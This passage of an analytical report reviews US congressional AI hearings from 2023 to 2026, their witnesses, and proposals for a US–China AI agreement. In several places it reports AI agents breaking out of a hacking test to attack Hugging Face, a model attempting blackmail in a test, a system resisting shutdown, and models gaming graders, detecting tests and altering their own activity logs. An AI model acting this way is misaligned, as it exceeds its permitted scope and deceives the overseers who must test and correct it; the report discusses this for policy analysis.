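| September 30, 2026, Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project, formerly OpenAI), Paul Ohm (Georgetown), Chris Painter (METR) | 1 former laboratory employee, 1 law professor, 1 testing organisation |
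| **Total** | **22 appearances** | **4 laboratory executives, 5 from other companies and trade groups, 1 former laboratory employee, 3 academic scientists, 1 China specialist, 8 others; no arms control practitioners and no serving officials** |

The names Ohm and Painter in the last row come from a viewer's comment under Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, which gives no affiliations. The count assumes that Painter is the one who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and not the former State Department cyber diplomat of the same name, who would come much closer to fitting the empty categories.

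Companies and their trade association supplied nine of the 22 witness appearances (41 percent), while business witnesses of all kinds made up about 17 percent of the historical dataset. No serving official appeared in the seven hearings, though officials were a quarter of witnesses historically. These contrasts are suggestive at best because the seven hearings are not a random sample, and well-known hearings tend to feature famous executives. The Commerce hearing alone accounts for four of the nine company witnesses. The sample leaves out other AI hearings, including ones in January and June 2026, as well as budget and nomination hearings, where officials often discuss AI. It also omits the September 23 shadow hearing, which has no official witness list.

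The evidence that arms control practitioners are absent looks stronger, because the House Select Committee on China's own witness lists show the same gap. They name 28 witnesses at nine hearings between November 2025 and September 2026. About half came from think tanks and universities, and seven came from companies. Three were serving officials, who all testified at one hearing in July. None of the 28 has a job description that mentions negotiating or verifying an agreement. The closest is probably David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which assesses foreign weapons.

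This gap exists partly because of how hearings get their subjects. A chair who announces a hearing on winning the AI race or preventing theft has no particular reason to invite a former inspector. But a US–China agreement would make that experience relevant. An executive can describe how a company conducts a training run, and a computer scientist can explain why someone might want to prevent one. Neither is likely to know how American inspectors gained access to Soviet missile sites, or what Washington had to let Soviet inspectors see in return. Serving intelligence officials could fill another part of the gap, but probably only in a closed session.

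### The motives of company witnesses

Because so many executives testify, members reasonably wonder what the companies want. The usual accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules for its own benefit. A large developer can spread the cost of licences, audits and security over billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up can't, so a strict rule may protect the companies that asked for it. An international cap on training could also preserve the current leaders' advantage.

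In September 2026 Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, after both their companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. Prior (2026) collected House Republicans' reactions in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*. Brad Knott was "very skeptical" of big businesses that wanted government to suppress their competition. Troy Downing asked why executives who feared the technology did not stop building it, and concluded that "there's something else going on there".

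Downing's argument is weaker than it sounds. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may not make anyone safer, so an executive could sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and still refuse to go first. Knott's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on bad faith. A sincere executive will still tend to propose the rules that his own company finds easiest to meet, and may not notice the bias. Companies also want different things. A cap on training might suit a laboratory that is ahead, but it would cost a chip designer sales, so Huang's interests as a witness are nearly the opposite of Amodei's.

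Companies can also influence a hearing without testifying. The House Committee on Rules' guide advises members to get questions from interest groups and to ask friendly witnesses what they would like to be asked. It warns only that opponents may accuse a member of being "scripted by lobbyists".

Committees still have a reason to invite executives, who know what their companies' models did in internal tests, while outsiders see only what the companies permit. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR got six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents, according to Kokotajlo. Former employees can fill part of the gap, and they no longer answer to the company. Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry,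 and Kokotajlo now runs an organisation identified with warnings about AI.

Kokotajlo also proposed a way to judge the companies without guessing at their motives. He argued that if they slow down, the pace of progress towards automating AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic will visibly fall. That would be a good test of whether a promised slowdown had happened, provided someone outside the companies could measure the pace, but it would not show whether a particular licensing rule had been drafted to keep competitors out.

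Critics of company witnesses mostly object to committees hearing them alone and taking their word. An executive's estimate of what inspections would cost is still useful, particularly if the committee also hears from someone who has worked as an inspector.

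## AI hearings from May 2023 to June 2026

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and one of his critics, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and Marcus had argued for years that systems of this kind were unreliable. Both men wanted an American agency that could license AI models, and they agreed on international oversight because they thought national rules would not be enough. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

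### A global body, in theory

Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that a new US agency could control American companies but not AI from abroad, and asked how anyone would give an international body the authority to regulate everyone fairly. In Hendrix's transcript of the May 2023 hearing, Marcus replies that the question is probably over his pay grade. He suggests that companies might support such a body because models are expensive to train, and no company would want to train 190 of them to satisfy 190 countries.

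Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent. He named three sources of American leverage: the supply chain for AI chips, the limited number of competitive chips, and the government's power over the companies. He thought the United States could use these to set standards that other countries would need to work with, although he knew the idea sounded naive.

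Altman's point about leverage was the more useful part of his answer. Countries let IAEA inspectors in because they agreed to by treaty. Altman did not explain what would lead China to make a similar agreement, and no senator asked him what AI inspectors would look for.

Lindsey Graham told Altman that a world organisation would never get this right without doing something about "the China part of it". Altman answered that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some controls had to have global effect. Graham then used his last minute to ask about drones that choose their own targets.

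Christopher Coons asked which international body should convene the talks. He mentioned the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a shared account of the science even when they disagree about policy. Marcus thought the UN, UNESCO and the OECD should all have some role, but said he wasn't qualified to pick the right model.

Some senators had doubts about an international approach. Peter Welch was more confident in an American agency than in international discussions, at least as a first step. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said that government regulation had five failures for every success, and he included the IAEA among his examples. He warned that AI companies would "run circles around" any regulator that lacked its own scientific experts.

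Jon Ossoff asked what a law should cover, which any treaty would also have to settle. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, and that it could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents, but admitted that this would be harder to define. Inspectors could perhaps check a computing threshold by counting chips and hours of use, but they would need access to the model itself to test its abilities.

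The subcommittee also discussed pausing AI development. Two months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Marcus had signed it, but he told Josh Hawley that he cared more about delaying public release than about pausing research. Altman wanted safety tests that a model must pass, "not a calendar clock pause". (The rush transcript attributes this answer to Hawley.) Blumenthal said the world would not wait. Cory Booker predicted, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race," and pointed out that no body existed to enforce a pause.

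Booker was right about enforcement, and for three years he was also right about the companies. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training after its agents had attacked or probed outside computers, according to Axios and the Associated Press. The pauses were voluntary, and no agreement required OpenAI's competitors to do the same.

Marcus's forecasts look too slow. He suggested that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, and that AI systems capable of much more self-improvement could arrive in two years or in twenty. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce that figure, so it should be treated with some caution, but the early end of Marcus's two-to-twenty-year range now seems the better guess.

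No one at the hearing promised to do anything about an international body. Blumenthal and Hawley promised more hearings, Welch said he would reintroduce his bill for a federal digital commission, and Altman agreed to send John Kennedy details of the safety tests he had in mind.

### Allies, rivals and a forecast about biology

The same subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, with five senators present. Blumenthal wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). His list of possible rules included licensing, independent testing and limits on AI in nuclear warfare. He said China apparently agreed on the nuclear limits. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but nothing in the hearing suggests that it contributed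 to their statement.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped develop modern AI, made the fullest case for international work. He asked for coordinated national and international regulation. He also wanted several highly secure laboratories to research defences against rogue AI, under multilateral oversight to keep the work from feeding an arms race. He wanted the United States to work with its allies so that no government would have sole power over a superhuman AI if it stopped being democratic, but he left open what to do about China.

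Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported an international coordinating body and proposed other rules, including a mandatory kill switch that would activate if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents met the first condition when they attacked Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most testable forecast. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said existing models could supply, though incompletely and unreliably, some of the specialist knowledge that weapons makers can't find in textbooks or on Google. He saw a substantial risk that in two to three years models would fill in all the missing steps and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

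That period ended in July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. No published laboratory trial seems to show that a 2026 model lets novices do the practical work. Amodei was about right on how fast the danger would grow, but the claim about "many more" attackers remains unproven, and much of the evidence comes from the company that made the forecast.

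Amodei first recommended that the United States secure the AI chip supply chain to keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. A secure lead, he said, would give the country room to impose strict safety standards on its own companies. Hawley asked about limiting Chinese components. Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about where American products ended up. Hawley then described a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and called for the United States to decouple its supply chain from China quickly.

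Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether there were rogue nations that "we need to bring into some international body of cooperation". On the first question, Russell ranked Britain second and said he thought people had slightly overstated the threat from China, where he had spent time the previous month. He said Chinese developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems and were strongest in surveillance. He had attended an awards event for 50 leading Chinese AI start-ups and estimated that about 40 of them sold mainly to state security.

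The assessment that China was far behind became outdated. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, and in April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee that Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. A 2023 plan for an agreement based on that assessment would soon have needed revision.

### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought the usual committee hearings could not keep up with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. With Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, he hosted nine "Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. More than 150 experts took part, by the Senate AI Working Group's count. Axios (2023) reported that the sessions took place behind closed doors.

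The eighth forum, on December 6, covered "doomsday scenarios", a phrase from its title. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for solutions. The participants were more varied than a typical hearing panel. Those listed in the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* included Bengio, the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific worked on biosecurity.

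Participants in the Senate's AI Insight Forum disagreed about how serious the problem was. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about uncontrollable AI for two decades. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. In the discussion, he told senators that the policy playbook of the past fifty years would not work. Omaar (2023) wrote *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. Omaar argued that technological breakthroughs often lead people to claim that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control, and that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about such grand and uncertain claims.

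The forum's organisers published the prepared statements but not the discussion, so outsiders can't tell whether these two had to answer each other, or whether any senator asked about China or a treaty. In his own summary of the private discussion, Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

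Schumer's closing remarks leaned towards technology policy. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points that he thought everyone could accept, starting with AI's potential to do both great good and great harm. He then said that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies made their models more modular. After the last forum, he promised further work in Congress, and the four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

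### Two hearings on leading the race

When Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, Republicans controlled it and Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. The hearing's title began "Winning the AI Race". Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require developers to get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous, though he had told Graham two years earlier that AI models should need licences.

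Altman had changed his position, though by less than it first appears. In 2023 he wanted licences only for models above some threshold, and he warned that regulation could slow American industry while China advanced. Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system, which made a strong answer more likely. Still, Altman did not use the occasion to ask for the agency he had once supported.

Speakers discussed other countries mainly as markets, whereas in 2023 Altman had described them as possible partners in setting standards. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the committee that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race. The action promised was domestic. Cruz said he would introduce a bill to create a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies could try out AI products under relaxed rules.

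Seven weeks later, on June 25, the House Select Committee on the CCP held "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee wanted to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes, according to its announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, eight from each party. They included Ro Khanna, who proposed an AI treaty the following year.

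Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the ranking member, made both arguments in his opening statement. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence and would use it for surveillance and suppression. He also played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity, and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise testified that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

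Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether those goals conflicted and how likely the country was to lose the AI race if it prioritized safety. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, worried more about America moving too slowly. He suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

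Mahnken offered this as a suspicion, and it was probably too strong. Some Chinese researchers and organisations, such as the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, do work on the risks. Their influence on the Chinese government is harder to know, but it would matter more for an agreement.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Clark both tried to avoid Johnson's trade-off by arguing that modest federal rules now would reduce the chance of extreme ones after an accident. Beall cited nuclear power, which he thought the United States lacked partly because regulators had overcorrected. In 2023 Altman had used the nuclear industry to show that international inspection could work. Both comparisons are reasonable because they concern different kinds of oversight. The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators decide how safe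 and expensive a power station has to be.

Neal Dunn, another Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark replied that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling it the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had held. That may be too generous, because in July 2023 Bengio and Russell had both testified about losing control of AI, and Blumenthal had described a system that resisted being turned off. Surprisingly, members of both parties raised the subject in 2025 at a hearing about beating China.

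Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked the most direct question about international rules in writing: which "non-negotiable norms" did countries need for military AI? Clark's reply in *Questions for the Record* (2025) opened with Anthropic's commitment to building reliable and steerable systems. That opening addressed how a company builds its models, whereas Moulton had asked what governments should refuse to do with them.

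### Chips as the common ground

By January 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. On January 14 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". The witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, asked Congress to reverse the decision.

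FDD's written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), disputed three claims. The first, from Jensen Huang, was that China was only "nanoseconds" behind. In response, the witness cited an Alibaba scientist who put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, and a former US official who estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The second claim was that China would become dependent on American chips if it could buy them. The witness replied that Beijing was heavily subsidising its own chip industry and regarded imports as a stopgap. The third claim was that America had already lost.

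The evidence on computing power is fairly persuasive because it comes from several sources, although Chinese engineers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage. It is a weaker guide to policy, because a large American lead could either help the United States win the AI race or give its negotiators something to trade.

The testimony covers only the first possibility. The witness compares export controls to Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, saying it rattled the Soviet Union, and argues that the US should let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars only to stay in second place. The international cooperation the witness recommends is with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chip-manufacturing equipment. The witness draws no lesson from the treaty Reagan signed in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles under inspection.

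In April the Select Committee held its hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. On June 11 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that senators from both parties wanted to keep America's lead. Jim Banks, a Republican, said that no contest mattered more to the country's future than beating China in AI.

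Participants disagreed about much else. Elizabeth Warren attacked the administration's AI policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that if the AI boom ended, heavy borrowing for infrastructure could damage pensions and jobs. Several Republicans feared that restricting American companies too tightly would help Chinese ones.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked David Feith, a former National Security Council official, how worried policymakers should be about advanced chips reaching China, and he answered, "I think, very worried." According to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026), several senators promoted three bipartisan bills to tighten export restrictions. Feith said Congress should pass all three.

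### From oversight to a race?

The hearing titles suggest a shift in focus from regulation to competition. In 2023 the Senate held hearings on "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and "Principles for Regulation". By 2025 and 2026, the titles were about winning, leading and dominance. Altman's answers on licensing and the disappearance of the IAEA comparison from the later testimony described here fit the same pattern.

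The comparison is imperfect because different committees held the earlier and later hearings. A Judiciary subcommittee with a Democratic chairman held both 2023 hearings. Republicans chaired all the later ones, in committees responsible for commerce, foreign affairs, export controls or competition with China. The Select Committee would probably have emphasised China in 2023 as well. A fairer test would follow one committee over several years.

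Senators also talked about competition from the beginning. Graham, Blumenthal and Booker all mentioned foreign rivals or an AI race at the first hearing, and Hawley was calling for decoupling by the second. Loss of control still came up in 2025, when Krishnamoorthi and Dunn raised it at a hearing on American leadership.

The purpose that witnesses gave for American control of chips did change. In 2023 Altman thought it could bring other countries into a system of common standards, and Amodei thought it could give the United States time for strict safety rules at home. At the 2026 hearings the main purpose was to keep China behind. Those aims can coexist for a while, since the United States can only bargain with an advantage it still has. But neither press account of the Banking hearing mentions anyone asking what China would have to accept, such as inspections of its data centers, before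 Washington relaxed the controls.

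## The autumn 2026 hearings on loss of control and a US–China agreement

A month after the Banking hearing, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

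Witnesses had warned Congress about losing control of AI since 2023, and members could now ask about an actual case. AI company leaders had also changed their position. On July 29 Sam Altman visited Capitol Hill and said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). A little over a year earlier he had told Ted Cruz that requiring developers to get advance approval would be disastrous. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly and let outside evaluators work permanently inside the laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it.

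Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, responded on CNN the next day. He didn't mind if the companies slowed down on their own, but he opposed an emergency moratorium from Congress "because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump made much the same argument that day, saying "who wins AI wins."

Johnson's objection helps explain why an agreement with China became the subject of a hearing. If the main argument against slowing down is that China would keep going, a limit on both countries would address it, provided the United States could verify China's compliance. Xi was due at the White House on September 24, which gave supporters of an agreement a deadline. Just before the summit, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in development, according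 to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A treaty needs about four times as many votes in a full Senate.

### Scientists from both countries

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had already brought American and Chinese researchers together without going through a committee. On April 29 he hosted a panel of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) names the four participants. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, were joined online from China by Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

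Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. All four panelists agreed that prominent warnings such as his were not overstated. Tegmark put the chance of civilisation collapsing at well above 20 percent if AI development stays unregulated. He worried mainly about superintelligence, and said companies were openly trying to build it without knowing how to control it. Zeng thought current systems already posed catastrophic risks, because people overestimate how much the technology understands. His institute had identified 94 classes of safety threat, all of which he traced to human behaviour reflected in the data models learn from.

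Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He said both countries had an interest in safety research and in helping poorer countries get access to AI. He said existing international efforts, such as the AI summits and UN bodies, were fragmented and less effective than they should be, which he blamed on tension between Washington and Beijing and uncertainty about the risks.

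Sanders overstated the case when he said at the panel that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified about it in July 2023, and Chuck Schumer had devoted half of a forum to long-term risks that December. But those discussions had not included anyone from China. Xue and Zeng do not speak for the Chinese government, and a Chinese academic has good reason to be careful in public about how Beijing treats AI. Even so, Xue advises on policy in China, and his answers are some evidence against Thomas Mahnken's suspicion, voiced in 2025, that China was having no parallel conversation about the risks.

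Hinton gave a closed briefing in September. Anything he said about China or a treaty may have influenced the people in the room, but closed briefings usually leave no public transcript for other members to cite or critics to answer.

### The session of September 23

Ro Khanna's session took place online at 1 p.m. on the day before Xi's visit to the White House. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) announced it as a "first-of-its-kind virtual hearing" on an agreement to "responsibly pace" AI development and address shared risks. Six days after the session, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Latest News* (2026) described it as a "congressional hearing" on the need for a binding, enforceable and verifiable agreement. The later description is more ambitious and makes the session sound more official than it was.

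The session was a shadow hearing, since the House Select Committee on China's *Latest News* (2026), a page with entries up to October 14, does not list it among the full hearings. The Democrats had called a September 15 session on human rights a "shadow hearing", but the announcement for September 23 did not use the term. By December Khanna was referring to the committee Democrats' "previous shadow hearing", very probably this one. The claim to be the first is more defensible, because although senators had asked about international bodies in 2023, none of the earlier AI hearings was called to consider a binding agreement with China.

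One of the witnesses was Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on how organisations govern their use of AI. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reports that she wanted governance to cover an AI system's whole life, from design to use. She cited simulated exercises in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises. Those exercises support her case for supervising agents after release, but they can't show how often such crises would happen.

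Vogel's argument that good governance doesn't slow innovation supports the case for shared testing standards, which a company might adopt at little cost, but it offers much less support for Khanna's boldest proposals, which are meant to slow development.

Khanna's five principles are pauses on recursive self-improvement and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), kill switches, audits and verification. Some would be much harder to write into a treaty than others.

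Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Kokotajlo told the Senate a week later that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that those companies have begun training AI to do the rest of the research process. To pause it, negotiators would need to specify how much of that work people must do themselves. The pause on AGI is also hard to define, because a model can beat people at mathematics and still fail at tasks that an office worker finds easy. Negotiators would have to agree on which tests determine whether a model is AGI.

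A kill switch is easier to define, but a developer can shut down a model only on computers it controls, not on copies that other people have downloaded. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so a strict rule could require them to change how they do business. Of the five, audits are the closest to something American companies have already offered, since Amodei has called for permanent evaluators. Khanna said he wanted verification to make sure that Beijing followed the rules. China would presumably want the same assurance about American laboratories, so Khanna would have to persuade Congress to let foreign inspectors in or to accept some other check that satisfied Beijing.

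All eleven Democrats on the Select Committee asked Trump on the day of the session to make AI a central topic of the summit. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The summit produced no binding limits. In a September 28 statement published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, praised Trump for keeping the summit's scope modest and said Xi would have liked it to "surrender America's advantage in AI".

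### The letters of late September

On September 29 the Select Committee's Democrats announced that Khanna had written again to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. He had earlier asked them to join American laboratories in committing to slow down until safeguards caught up. None of them replied by his deadline of September 22, the day before the session.

In the new letters, IANS reported, Khanna turned most of his principles into questions. He asked whether the companies were building or planning AI that could improve itself, and when they expected to develop AGI or superintelligence. He asked about kill switches and about testing before release, including whether the companies tested models on machines disconnected from outside networks and screened them for dangerous biological abilities. He also asked whether the companies would join US–China working groups on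 verification technology and admit independent inspectors.

Those are good questions for a negotiator, but the letters were not well designed to get answers. Khanna accused the same companies of involvement in human rights abuses, of censorship, of helping China's military and intelligence services, and of copying American models. He told them that each refusal would "only strengthen the case" for a treaty between the governments. But a Chinese company would take a considerable risk by promising an American politician access for inspectors without Beijing's approval, whatever its managers thought of the idea. Congress can therefore infer little from the companies' silence about what the Chinese government would accept.

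Khanna's letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could be more useful. He asked for a formal assessment of how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. He also asked for one on what Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand about catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second assessment would address Mahnken's suspicion with better sources than a think tank witness is likely to have. Khanna also urged the agencies to develop ways of monitoring China's leading AI laboratories. As a member of the minority, he could not compel the agencies to act, and a classified answer would probably reach few of his colleagues.

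### The Senate hearing of September 30

The following day, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held an official hearing on the risks of advanced AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim was its senior Democrat. The witnesses were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Ohm and Chris Painter.

Kokotajlo told senators that the Hugging Face agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway. They had received some training meant to align them with their developers' intentions, and had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He worried that in a year or two people might not notice similar behaviour, for three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to what they will do elsewhere. Developers have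 been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Models are also getting very good at hacking, and researchers have already seen them try to fool grading systems and alter the records of their own activity.

He then described what would happen if companies automated AI research. People who now manage AI systems roughly as they would employees would become more like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand work that kept speeding up. He quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more. Selsam's habits may not be typical of the whole laboratory, but his position makes the admission worth taking seriously.

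Kokotajlo made two recommendations, both about American policy. He wanted far more transparency from AI companies, citing the limits on METR's investigation at OpenAI. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to useful products, safety research and lower prices.

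A limit of that kind has the advantage of being a number. It would still need careful drafting, because safety research is also AI research and a company could relabel other projects as safety work. The total amount of computing power used for AI research matters as well as the share, because a company that cut its share from 50 percent to 10 percent while its computing power grew fivefold would be doing as much AI research as before.

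Kokotajlo's opening statement does not mention China, a treaty or any other international limits. He described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that Congress can regulate without China's agreement. But this does not answer Johnson's objection, because a senator who accepted everything Kokotajlo said about the two companies could still vote against slowing them down for fear of helping DeepSeek.

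Hawley was interested partly in legal liability. According to a viewer who watched the two-hour hearing and commented on Kokotajlo's published statement, Hawley thought the law should be clear about when AI companies are responsible for harm. By the same account, Kokotajlo agreed that liability was necessary but thought it would not be enough. The commenter plausibly argued that companies have a great deal of money to gain by reaching AGI first and that penalties may come long after the harm. Liability also suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because it depends on someone surviving to sue and on the company being able to pay.

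### The shadow hearing of December 3

Khanna's next session on AI and China took place in the Cannon House Office Building on December 3, two days after Jensen Huang's interview. The three witnesses were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had told senators in 2023 to expect loss of control over very capable AI; Ben Angel Chang, the founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The Democrats had planned to ask them about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in the most advanced models, China's progress and AGI.

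Khanna now gave more weight to competition. He said that losing the AI race to China would be a "nightmare" for the economy and national security, and that Congress could not regulate and tax AI to protect jobs if Chinese models became the default. He also thought winning without safeguards would be dangerous, and proposed "competing with common sense". He may have been trying to reach members who cared more about China than about AI risk. His position also shows a problem with his proposed pauses, because a country that wants to stay ahead will be reluctant to stop before it is sure its rival has stopped too.

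Khanna didn't expect Trump to negotiate a comprehensive treaty, so he suggested three areas for quicker action. The first was cyberattacks. He said American models generally had better safeguards, while people could freely download Chinese models that had far fewer. He wanted Xi to stop Chinese companies from automating attacks. He cited Amodei's warning that an AI-run botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could bring down the internet in as little as six months. Khanna argued that Beijing had its own reasons to act, because such a collapse would hurt China as much as the United States.

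The shared interest is real, and this proposal probably has a better chance than the pauses. But Khanna's comparison of American and Chinese safeguards was too favorable to the American side. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and they attacked during the company's own testing. Rules covering only publicly available models would not have applied to them. New restrictions on Chinese models would also not affect copies people have already downloaded.

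Khanna's second proposal was to restrict access to advanced AI models for biology, which could help researchers find new drugs but also help someone design a weapon. "America must impose this on our companies, and China must impose this on theirs," he said, according to EdexLive. Each government could start without waiting for a treaty, much as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested for reducing AI risks in general. But each would have to trust the other's enforcement, at least until they agreed on a way to check it.

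The third area was AGI, which Khanna wanted to stop "while we can". He thought it might exist by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029. The proposal was hardly narrower, since his five principles already included a pause on AGI, and it would need the sort of treaty he had just said Trump would not deliver.

### Rival accounts of the race

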